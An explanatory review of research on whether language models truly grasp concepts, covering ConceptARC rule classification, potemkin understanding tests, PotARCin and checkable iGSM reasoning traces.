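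Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, point out that a right answer to one ARC puzzle doesn't show that the solver understands the concept behind it, because some other strategy may have worked on that grid. ConceptARC tests each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", with ten easier puzzles that have three test grids each, so a trick that works on one puzzle is unlikely to work on all ten.

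### One puzzle and three rules

One ConceptARC puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. The table shows a smaller, invented version with three objects in each grid. The numbers stand for colours, and models usually receive the grids as rows of these digits.

| | Objects from top to bottom | What should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Red (2), grey (5), green (3) | Grey |
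| Demonstration 2 | Blue (1), magenta (6), yellow (4) | Magenta |
| Test A | Green (3), cyan (8), red (2) | Cyan |
| Test B | Orange (7), yellow (4), blue (1) | Yellow |

In both demonstrations, the object that remains is in the middle and has the highest number. A solver that notices only the number gets test A right and test B wrong.

| Rule | Class | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top and bottom objects | Correct and intended | Right | Right |
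| Keep the object with the highest number | Correct but unintended | Right | Wrong |
| Remove red and blue objects | Incorrect | Wrong | Wrong |

Unlike an incorrect rule, an unintended rule fits the demonstrations. The rule about red and blue objects is incorrect because green and yellow objects also disappear.

Some rules are hard to classify. "Keep the middle object" fits every grid in the table and differs from the intended rule only when there are more than three objects. Markers might disagree about whether it is the same idea in other words.

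### Right grids with unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, since revised), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave models all the ConceptARC puzzles, once as digits and once as images. They counted each test grid separately, making 480 tasks. The models had to return a rule and a finished grid together. The team, which includes two of ConceptARC's designers, then sorted the rules by hand into the three classes.

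For comparison, Beger and colleagues used the answers that Moskvichev and colleagues had collected online from 415 people, who saw the puzzles as images. The models in the table used medium reasoning effort and could run Python code. The shares of intended rules are calculated from the percentages Beger and colleagues reported.

| | Text: grid right | Text: intended rule | Images: grid right | Images: intended rule |
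|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | | | 73% | At least 54% |

On the text tasks, o3 did slightly better than people on their first attempt, and without Python it reached 77.1%. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Accuracy is also a misleading way to compare models, because o3 solved 20 percentage points more of the text tasks than Claude, yet the two stated the intended rule equally often.

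The figure for people is a minimum because Moskvichev and colleagues asked for a rule only after a correct solution, and some people who got the grid wrong may still have known the rule.

The class of a rule is a good predictor of whether the grid will be right. The next table shows how often o3's grid was right for each class of rule it stated.

| o3's rule | Text: tasks | Text: grid right | Images: tasks | Images: grid right |
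|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 96% | 192 | 51% |
| Correct but unintended | 137 | 55% | 89 | 30% |
| Incorrect | 65 | 35% | 171 | 9% |

When puzzles were given as text, models that stated the intended rule almost always produced the right grid, while those that stated an unintended rule did so only about half the time. The rule may not fully explain this gap, because harder puzzles may lead to both unintended rules and wrong grids. Still, the gap is what one would expect if the unintended rules were shortcuts that work on some grids and fail on others.

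One right grid is weak evidence that o3 has the intended rule rather than an unintended one. If a tester starts with even odds between the two, a right grid raises the probability of the intended rule to only about 63%. Reading the rule o3 states gives the tester information that the grid doesn't provide.

### What the unintended rules look like

Beger and colleagues give examples from all three models. The last column adds a case that would defeat each rule.

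| Concept | Model | Rule, in brief | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below | o3 | Extend the highest-numbered colour upwards over the other colour | The two colours exchange numbers |
| Top and bottom in 3D | Claude Sonnet 4 | The shape at the bottom of the pile is the one that fills the least of its bounding box | A shape higher up has more gaps |
| Inside and outside | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Erase magenta cells that touch a black area connected to the grid's edge | A magenta block is three cells thick, so its centre survives |

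o3's rule depends on a coincidence. In the demonstrations, the colour that should spread happens to have the higher code. Anyone who numbered the colours differently would break the rule without changing the picture.

Claude's rule is a proxy for a shape's position in the pile. Shapes at the bottom are partly covered, so they tend to fill less of the rectangle around them. The rule works on the demonstrations and all of the puzzle's test grids, so no accuracy score on this puzzle could distinguish it from the intended rule.

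Gemini's rule is much closer to the intended concept than o3's rule about colour numbers, so putting them in the same class hides an important difference. Gemini's rule checks for a connection to the edge of the grid, which is a reasonable way to define "outside" and one a programmer might well use. It would fail on thick objects, but it looks more like an incomplete definition than a rule that works by coincidence.

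Whether such rules count against a model depends on the question being asked. Beger and colleagues ask whether models reason with humanlike abstractions, and most people would not give a rule about connected cells. If understanding instead means having a method that works in all the cases it covers, an unfamiliar method is fine as long as it keeps working. Provided the raters classed the rules correctly, 27% is therefore an upper limit on the share of o3's correct grids that rested on rules that would fail in some of those cases.

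A tester could settle many of these cases by making new grids where the stated and intended rules give different answers, like test B in the miniature puzzle. This would show whether the stated rule fails and, where it does, whether the model still follows it.

### Good rules with wrong grids

When the puzzles are presented as images, accuracy understates how often the models find the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but solved only 29.2%, and Gemini stated it about four times as often as it produced the right grid. When o3 did state the intended rule, its grid was still wrong about half the time.

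Many of these failures come from misreading the picture. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as the wrong grid size or a slightly misplaced object, in 49% of o3's responses to images and 77% of Gemini's. With Python, o3's accuracy on images rose from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because the model could use image-processing software.

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model describe each picture in words without seeing the others, then infer the rule with the help of the descriptions. Models did much better this way on three sets of similar puzzles. The improvement should come from better perception, because describing the pictures one at a time can't reveal what they have in common. The team also read the reasoning traces of failed attempts and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. That figure may be somewhat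 high, because the team assigned each failure to its earliest error and perception comes first.

A low score on images is therefore weak evidence that a model can't find the rule. The rule it states can show that it came closer to the correct rule than its answer suggests.

### How reliable the classes are

Beger and colleagues acknowledge that sorting the rules involved some subjectivity, and they discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. Random errors by raters would affect the rules stated by people and models alike, so they could not easily produce a gap as large as that between 27% and 7%.

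Raters could be systematically biased in favor of people's rules over models' rules. Models often write exact procedures, in which faults are easy to see. People write loosely, and a rater may read the intended idea into a vague sentence. Someone who writes "get rid of the ones on the ends" for the miniature puzzle would probably get credit for the intended rule, even if they hadn't thought about what happens with five objects.

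Beger and colleagues also ran three models three times each on 48 of the text tasks, without Python. The overall rates were fairly steady across runs, but the results for individual tasks varied more.

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rules, all runs | 59.9% | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| Tasks with the same class of rule in all three runs | 54.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% |
| Tasks with the grid right every time or wrong every time | 81.3% | 52.1% | 72.9% |

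A model that states the intended rule on one run may state a shortcut rule for the same task on the next. Some of this variation may come from the raters. Even so, it makes a single run a poor test of whether a model has the concept needed for a particular puzzle, though one run still gives a fair estimate of how often the model finds intended rules.

A stated rule is also useless as evidence if it is unrelated to the model's grid. On text, Beger and colleagues judged that the rule accurately described the model's own grid in 98.1% of o3's responses, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's, excluding responses with an unreadable grid or an unclear rule. So the models rarely state one rule and apply another. But a model could still find the grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit it, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain the rules reflect the models' actual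 reasoning.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

People saw only coloured grids, so they had no digits to exploit. A person given rows of numbers might also notice that the highest one always remains. Wang, Huang and colleagues think people find the digit format far harder, but they did not measure this.

The digit format doesn't fully explain the unintended and incorrect rules. When o3 worked from images, 30% of its correct grids still came with such rules, about the same share as on text. Some of those rules may have come from misread images, and o3 could use Python to turn the images back into numbers. Testing people on the digit version would most directly show how much the format matters.

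Beger and colleagues tested how much a newer model, GPT-5.2, depends on the digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, which leaves the puzzles unchanged. They ran the model twice on the public evaluation puzzles from the original ARC set, ARC-AGI-1, and from its harder successor.

| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
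| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

They suggest that training on ARC puzzles has fitted models to the usual number codes for colours. This is plausible, but models may also find strings of punctuation harder to read. Shuffling the ten digits among the colours would distinguish the two explanations, because it would break the usual link between colour and number while keeping the text as familiar as before.

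The raters also could not classify 18.8% of the rules that people gave with correct grids, because the rules were missing, unclear or did not answer the question. Excluding these raises the people's share of unintended and incorrect rules from about 7% to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since many people write carelessly, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the unclassified rules.

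The original study also removed 55 of its 482 participants for giving empty or nonsensical explanations. This makes people's explanations look better, and no one filtered the models' explanations this way. These choices made sense in a study of how well motivated people can solve puzzles, but they make the size of the gap between people and models uncertain. People probably still find the intended rule more often than models do.

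### A model as judge of the reasoning

Sorting rules by hand takes time, so some researchers use a model instead. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used a judge model to score how well the solver had understood the concept, based only on the solver's reasoning trace. The solver attempted 160 ConceptARC tasks three times each. In 38% of the 480 attempts, the score did not match the correctness of the answer, because the solver either got the right answer by flawed reasoning or the wrong answer despite sound reasoning.

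The 38% combines two opposite errors, so it doesn't show whether accuracy overestimates or underestimates the solver. The same calculation for o3 in the study by Beger and colleagues gives 23% on text and 28% on images, if only intended rules count as understanding. Most of the mismatches on text were correct grids for which o3 didn't state the intended rule, while most on images were wrong grids for which it did.

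The judge's own mistakes also count as mismatches. If understanding and correctness always went together, a judge that was wrong 20% of the time would still produce a 20% mismatch. Model graders of proofs make mistakes at least that often on some kinds of solution, so the 38% is weak evidence about the solver until it is checked against human ratings.

### Ten test grids for each puzzle

More test grids can expose a shortcut without anyone reading the rule. With text input, o3 got 96% of grids right when its rule was intended and 55% when it was unintended. If those rates applied independently to every grid, o3 would get ten out of ten about 66% of the time with the intended rule and less than 1% of the time with the unintended one. In practice, results on different grids may not be independent, since a shortcut like Claude's can work on every grid a designer happens to make, but ten grids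 are still a much better test than one.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates such puzzles. The program combines a layout, a selector that picks out certain objects, and an action that changes them. In the miniature puzzle, the selector picks the top and bottom objects and the action removes them. The team made 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They checked all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

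The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

| If the model | At least one grid right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Either had a puzzle's rule and never slipped, or got every grid wrong | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Had the same independent chance on every grid | Over 99.9% | 1.1% |
| Actual result for Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2% | 23.2% |

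In 70% of the puzzles, the model solved some grids and failed others. It may have had a partial rule or a shortcut that fits only some grids, or it may have had the right rule and made mistakes writing out the grid, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Mondorf and colleagues marked only the grids, so their scores can't separate these explanations. Asking for the rule as well would help, because a model that states the right rule but gets the grid wrong has probably made a mistake writing it out.

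Unsolvable puzzles are unlikely to explain much of the result, because at least one model solved all ten grids in 68.9% of the puzzles. The models also had particular trouble with some concepts. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right for "center" but only 40% for "order", 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". The last three concepts require comparing or counting objects.

A further experiment suggests that three demonstrations often leave a learner with too many possible rules. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small image-processing network from scratch on the demonstrations of each puzzle. With three demonstrations, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles, and with 24, it did so in 58.3%. Extra demonstrations eliminate rules that fit by coincidence, such as "the highest number survives". The large models were not given the extra demonstrations, so this doesn't show that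 they would improve as much.

### How the models represent the puzzles

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activations just after the third demonstration and averaged them over eight different sets of demonstrations for the same puzzle. They then measured how often two puzzles that share a property have more similar activations than two that don't. This would happen 50% of the time by chance.

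| Shared property | Share of comparisons at the layer where actions separate best |
|---|---|
| Action (such as recolouring, removing or moving) | 73.4% |
| Concept (such as "inside and outside") | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Selector (which objects change) | 57.7% |

Because puzzles with the same action might simply look alike, the team compared only puzzles with similar visual features, such as grid size and the mix of colours. The figure for actions fell only slightly, to 71.6%. The model therefore seems to do more than remember particular grids, representing something like "this puzzle removes things" in a way that carries over between quite different puzzles.

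The grouping is weaker evidence about the shortcuts. "Remove the top and bottom objects" and "keep the object with the highest number" both remove two objects, so a model could group the miniature puzzle correctly by action while using either rule. The rules differ in how they select the objects, and grouping by selector is the weakest in the table. Many of the unintended rules that Beger and colleagues found, including all three in the table of examples, also choose the wrong cells or objects to change.

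Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. A model may represent the action without using that representation to solve the puzzle. They propose shifting the activations towards another group, such as puzzles about moving objects, and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

### Newer models and other uses of the rule

By 2026, the best models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models that solve its puzzles can use the same rule in other ways. Given the demonstrations, a model had to do five things, each in a fresh conversation:

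- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

Programs marked all the answers. On 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% in the ordinary format. Each of the five models in the study passed all five tests on a share of puzzles that was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary score. The ranking also changed, because Gemini and Claude scored about the same in the ordinary format, but Gemini passed all five tests on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%.

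Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a solver that passes each test 90% of the time, independently, passes all five only 59% of the time. Some answers may also be marked wrong unfairly, because several rules can fit the demonstrations. A model that inferred from the miniature puzzle that the highest number survives would reject a valid example of the intended rule, even though its own rule fits the demonstrations.

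The team therefore looked at cases in which the model's program had solved the demonstrations and the original test grid. When the model got another of the tests wrong, its answer matched its program's output only 21% of the time. *PotARCin* presents this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But if a program is right in every case, any wrong answer must contradict it, so the 21% can come only from programs that passed the check but differed from the intended rule elsewhere. The figure does show that most of these errors don't follow from a mistaken program. Measuring how often models contradict themselves would require the share of all answers that conflict with a correct program.

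The models did far worse on 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, passing all five tests on 1% to 8% of them. The team thinks these puzzles are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, and it kept any puzzle that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the models relied on memory. But at least two of the models, or their predecessors, had trained on the public puzzles, which may account for some of their success on those puzzles.

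## Defining a concept and then using it

In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what the term meant, and it answered correctly. They then asked it to fill in the missing last word of the third line in a four-line verse. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so a word such as "about" would have completed the scheme, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that they don't rhyme, so ignorance of how the words sound doesn't explain the mistake.

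They call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes a test that would establish understanding in a person but doesn't understand the concept. In the grid puzzles, models rarely stated one rule and applied another, but they had to work out the rule themselves. A model can repeat the definition of a rhyme scheme without working anything out, because many textbooks contain it.

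### Why a short exam can be enough for people

A teacher can find out whether a student knows what a haiku is with a few questions, even though there are countless possible poems. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way.

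Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$, under which a text $x$ is valid if $f(x) = 1$ and invalid if $f(x) = 0$. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of texts such that every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ is equal to $f^*$. A person who gets the whole keystone set right therefore has the concept.

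Here is an invented example with four interpretations of "ABAB". The last three columns give the final words of a verse's four lines.

| Interpretation | The correct definition | out, frost, shout, lost | out, shout, frost, lost | out, frost, soft, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 and 3 rhyme, and so do 2 and 4 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lines 1 and 2 rhyme, and so do 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
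| Only lines 2 and 4 have to rhyme | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts the correct definition, but checks only lines 2 and 4 in a verse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If people can have only the interpretations in the top three rows, the definition alone is a keystone set, because it counts as valid only under the correct interpretation. If a model can also have the interpretation in the bottom row, the definition is no longer enough. Adding the "shout" verses doesn't help, so the examiner has to include the verse with "soft". Four yes-or-no items allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of answers, and if a model could give any of them, the examiner would need all four items.

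Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models if models' possible interpretations, $\mathcal{F}_l$, are the same as people's. This condition is stricter than necessary. An exam still works if every wrong interpretation a model can have, however strange, leads to a wrong answer on at least one question. Passing an exam also remains good evidence that a model will pass similar exams, but it may not show that the model can use the concept elsewhere.

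*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes a similar argument from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A model doesn't belong to that population, so its score may not mean what the same score means for a person.

### Seven models and 32 concepts

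Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They used the definition of each concept as the keystone, marked all 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. Each model also had to use the concepts in three ways.

- Classifying meant deciding whether an example fits the concept. For the biases, the examples were 40 Reddit posts, and the majority verdict of three psychologists served as the right answer.
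- Generating meant writing an example that met extra conditions. A prompt might ask for an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity", or for a game in which exactly one player has a strategy that is always best.
- Editing meant changing an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, as in the verse about winter.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task so that chance performance scores 1. A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates.

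| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

These averages hide large differences between subjects. Gemini misclassified about 18% of the game theory examples but failed every time it had to generate one. Each model generated only one example per concept, so the generation failure rate is based on at most nine responses. Still, a model that usually recognises a concept but can't generate an example that meets extra conditions may be struggling more with the conditions than with the concept.

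DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, the fewest of any model, but 41% of the Reddit posts used for the psychological biases, tied for the most. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists' answer key, because whether the writer of a post overestimates how much other people notice them is partly a matter of opinion.

### Adding uses to the keystone set

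Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times, not just state it, before crediting the student with understanding it. They therefore simulated longer exams, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more classification questions correctly. The average share of concepts understood was 0.19 when the exam required only a definition and 0.40 when it also required four correct classifications.

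The paper calls the gain modest, although the figure doubled. Ten right answers in a row is also a demanding standard. A model with an independent 91% chance of getting each question right would meet it only about 40% of the time.

The odds of understanding rose from 0.19/0.81 to 0.40/0.60, a factor of about 2.8, so each correct classification multiplied the odds by about 1.3. If models without the concept could only guess, each correct classification would have multiplied the odds by about 2. The actual factor was smaller because models get most classification questions right even on concepts they don't fully understand.

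### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that fails to use a concept may have a consistent but mistaken interpretation of it, or no consistent interpretation at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether its own text was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and less than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

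These contradictions complicate the formal argument, which assumes that each model has a single fixed interpretation. GPT-4o put "soft" in the verse and then seemed to recognise that it didn't rhyme, so no single function $f$ describes its behaviour. If a model's answers vary like this, one wrong answer doesn't show which interpretation it has. DeepSeek-R1 fits the argument better. It rarely contradicted itself but still misclassified almost a quarter of the examples, so many of its errors may come from a stable misreading or a disputed answer key. However, the examples that models write themselves may be easy, which would make the models look more consistent than they are.

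Another test started with questions from MMLU. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, produce a subtly wrong version of each answer, and then grade the answers. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Across all nine models, the grades differed from what they should have been 31% of the time.

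Mancoridis and colleagues treat the doubled figure, 0.62, as a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. But the figure is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every wrong grade comes from misunderstanding the concept. Models that can solve a problem often overlook errors in a solution to it, and here they were instructed to accept only completely correct answers. Such grading errors may also explain why o3-mini contradicted itself 33% of the time in this test but almost never did so about its own examples.

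### Do people who know a definition use it?

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers about the verse, but they didn't test people on any of the tasks. As evidence, they present selected failures that they think a person who understood the concept would avoid. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The critic still sees the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would fail less often. The critic also halves all the potemkin rates to undo the doubling, which makes the figures for generating and editing too low.

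Research on mathematics students supports the objection about definitions. Asghari's *Surprises from mathematics education research* reviews a 2004 study by Edwards and Ward, who interviewed eight students on a university algebra course. The students had to decide whether objects satisfied definitions they could see throughout. Some ignored the definition of a new kind of multiplication and treated it as a more familiar operation, such as multiplying out brackets.

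Some people can also state a definition themselves and then not use it. Stevens, in *Concept Image*, describes a study by Vinner and Dreyfus in which some of the 271 college students and 36 teachers defined a function correctly but didn't use the definition when they judged examples. A function assigns exactly one output to each input, so a rule that gives 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others is a function. Common reasons for rejecting a function included a gap in its graph and a rule that changed partway.

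For such concepts, a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. The formal argument holds, because it leaves open which questions form the keystone set, but the experiment is weaker evidence that models misunderstand in ways people don't. It is still hard to imagine someone choosing "soft" if they can explain ABAB and know that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but much easier to imagine an economics student who defines an equilibrium correctly and then fails to construct a game with a specified one. A fair comparison would give people the same tasks and report their potemkin rate for each concept.

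At least one related study did test people as well as models. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* depicts physical concepts as abstract patterns in grids, so models can't rely on familiar wording. GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 40% below people. This supports the view that models have more trouble than people using some concepts, though models can also have trouble reading grids.

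### Slips and missing knowledge

A model can fail to use a concept for reasons that have little to do with the concept. In one task, GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any length between 5 and 9 is correct. The prompt told it to give only a number, so it could not write out the steps for finding the limits. Similarly, writing a haiku requires counting syllables, which is awkward for a model that reads text as tokens.

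Repeating a task with different content helps to identify slips. If a model usually completes ABAB verses correctly, "soft" was probably a slip. A model that always rhymes the third line with its neighbours has probably learned the wrong procedure.

A tester can also use the prompt to supply facts the model may fail to retrieve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A. For example, they can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. They reverse the facts easily when these are in the prompt, so the problem is retrieving the fact, not understanding the relation.

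*KLEAR* (2026) applies this method to Korean questions that require the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. When the prompt included the knowledge, seven of the eight models answered at least 83.3% of the middle-level questions correctly. At the hardest level, accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, and adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised it by another 2.9 to 15.3 points. Models therefore sometimes fail to apply knowledge even when the prompt supplies it.

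### Later models

All seven models in the main experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on late-2026 models, so the potemkin rates are a poor guide to current models. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven trained to reason at length, did no better overall than the others, although the reasoning models contradicted themselves much less.

Related tests have found similar gaps in somewhat newer models. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models chose strategies for firms competing over location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 29.6% of trials but never carried one out. GPT-5-mini described one in 37.0% and carried one out in 18.5%. Both models are small, and each percentage is probably based on only 27 trials, since all of them are multiples of 1/27.

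With a different prompt, GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy in 7 of 27 trials (25.9%) and carried one out in the same number. *Scaffolding the Strategist* presents this as closing the gap between description and action, but also lists a gap of 14.8%, or 4 trials, for the same prompt. That figure would make sense if it counts trials with a correct description and a wrong action. If so, GPT-5-mini failed to carry out four of the seven strategies it described correctly, and the totals match only because it acted correctly in four other trials without a correct description.

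*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) also compares averages. It takes a model's accuracy in identifying the beliefs, emotions and intentions of characters in a story and subtracts its accuracy in predicting what they will do. Here too, the difference could be zero even if the model identifies a belief and then ignores it in many cases.

*CNeo-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing answers about the same item. Models explain a new Chinese word and then restore the expression it came from. If a model does both correctly for $A$ words, and explains another $B$ correctly but fails to restore them, its failure rate is $B/(A+B)$, the same calculation as an undoubled potemkin rate. *CNeo-Bench* attributes the failures partly to how rarely the restoration task appears in training. If so, models do well on the familiar task and badly on the unfamiliar one,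 as one would expect from pattern matching.

### Testing explanations together with uses

A correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that has only memorised the definition can usually give it too. Suppose that 98% of models that understand a concept can define it, and so can 90% of those that don't. Starting from even odds, a correct definition raises the probability of understanding to only 52%. Suppose the model also has to use the concept in three tasks, and that a model passes each task 85% of the time if it understands the concept and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If the results are independent, passing all three as well raises the probability to 91%.

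The tasks are more likely to be independent if they differ in kind, since a trick for classifying verses may not help a model write one. They should also include cases where a plausible wrong interpretation gives the wrong answer, like the verse with "soft". A tester shouldn't require a model to pass all three tasks, because even a model with the concept would fail at least one 39% of the time.

A tester should not require a good definition either. GPT-5-mini sometimes acted correctly without describing the strategy, and most people speak grammatically but cannot state the rules. The working definition of understanding requires only a general method, so a model can understand a concept that it explains badly.

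## Word problems whose reasoning can be checked by program

A model can write out a solution whose steps don't support its answer, and in ordinary language only a careful reader will notice. A program can check every step of a solution in iGSM, a collection of synthetic word problems that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*. Software generates each problem from a graph of which quantity depends on which, and the program compares the solution with that graph. Two teams have trained small models on these problems with the same recipe. One concluded that the models learn to reason, while the other concluded that the models' reasoning traces are poor evidence of reasoning.

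### One problem and four checks

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give an example with four facts:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the small intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small.

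| Symbol | Quantity | Calculation | Result modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
| A | Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 | 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | Same as A | 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| z | Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

No sentence in the problem defines the last two quantities, so the solver has to work out that ilea and salivary glands are both organs. The solver also has to ignore the information about walruses. The problem takes five operations, because copying a value or stating a given one also counts.

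A trace is valid if it passes four checks.

| Check | An error that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Each step uses only symbols that the trace has already defined | Calculating m before defining Q |
| Each step uses exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes | m = A + w |
| The arithmetic is right modulo 23 | 21 × 16 = 15 |
| The trace ends with the quantity in the question | Stopping at m |

The program's second check is strict enough to reject A + w, which a teacher might well accept as a sensible substitution because A and Q are equal in the problem.

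The program also doesn't check which operation combines the inputs, as Puduppully and colleagues point out. If a model added in the last step of the marsh problem instead of multiplying, it would get 21 + 16 = 37, which is also 14 modulo 23. The trace would pass all four checks and the answer would be right, although adding manatees to organs makes no sense. Usually a wrong operation gives a wrong answer. In one of their examples, a model multiplies the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. Its trace counts as valid, but it answers 22 instead of 20.

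### The evidence for learned reasoning

Ye and colleagues trained small transformers, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, only on iGSM, which let them rule out contamination. They also sorted the problems by solution template, the pattern of steps left after removing the names and numbers, and used different templates for training and testing. Problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion templates. Training used about 51 million problems, so a model can't have memorised more than a small fraction of those templates.

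The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. They solved 99.1% of new problems with 15 operations and 76.8% of those with 23. A solution counted only if every step passed the check. Ye and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a reasoning skill instead of memorising templates. OpenAI's GPT-4, by comparison, could not learn to solve problems with 11 operations from a few examples in the prompt.

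Their second argument is that the models almost never calculated anything they didn't need, even though a solver could reach the answer by calculating every quantity in the problem until it got to the one in the question. To avoid unneeded calculations, a model has to identify the needed quantities before it starts writing, since even the first line could be unnecessary.

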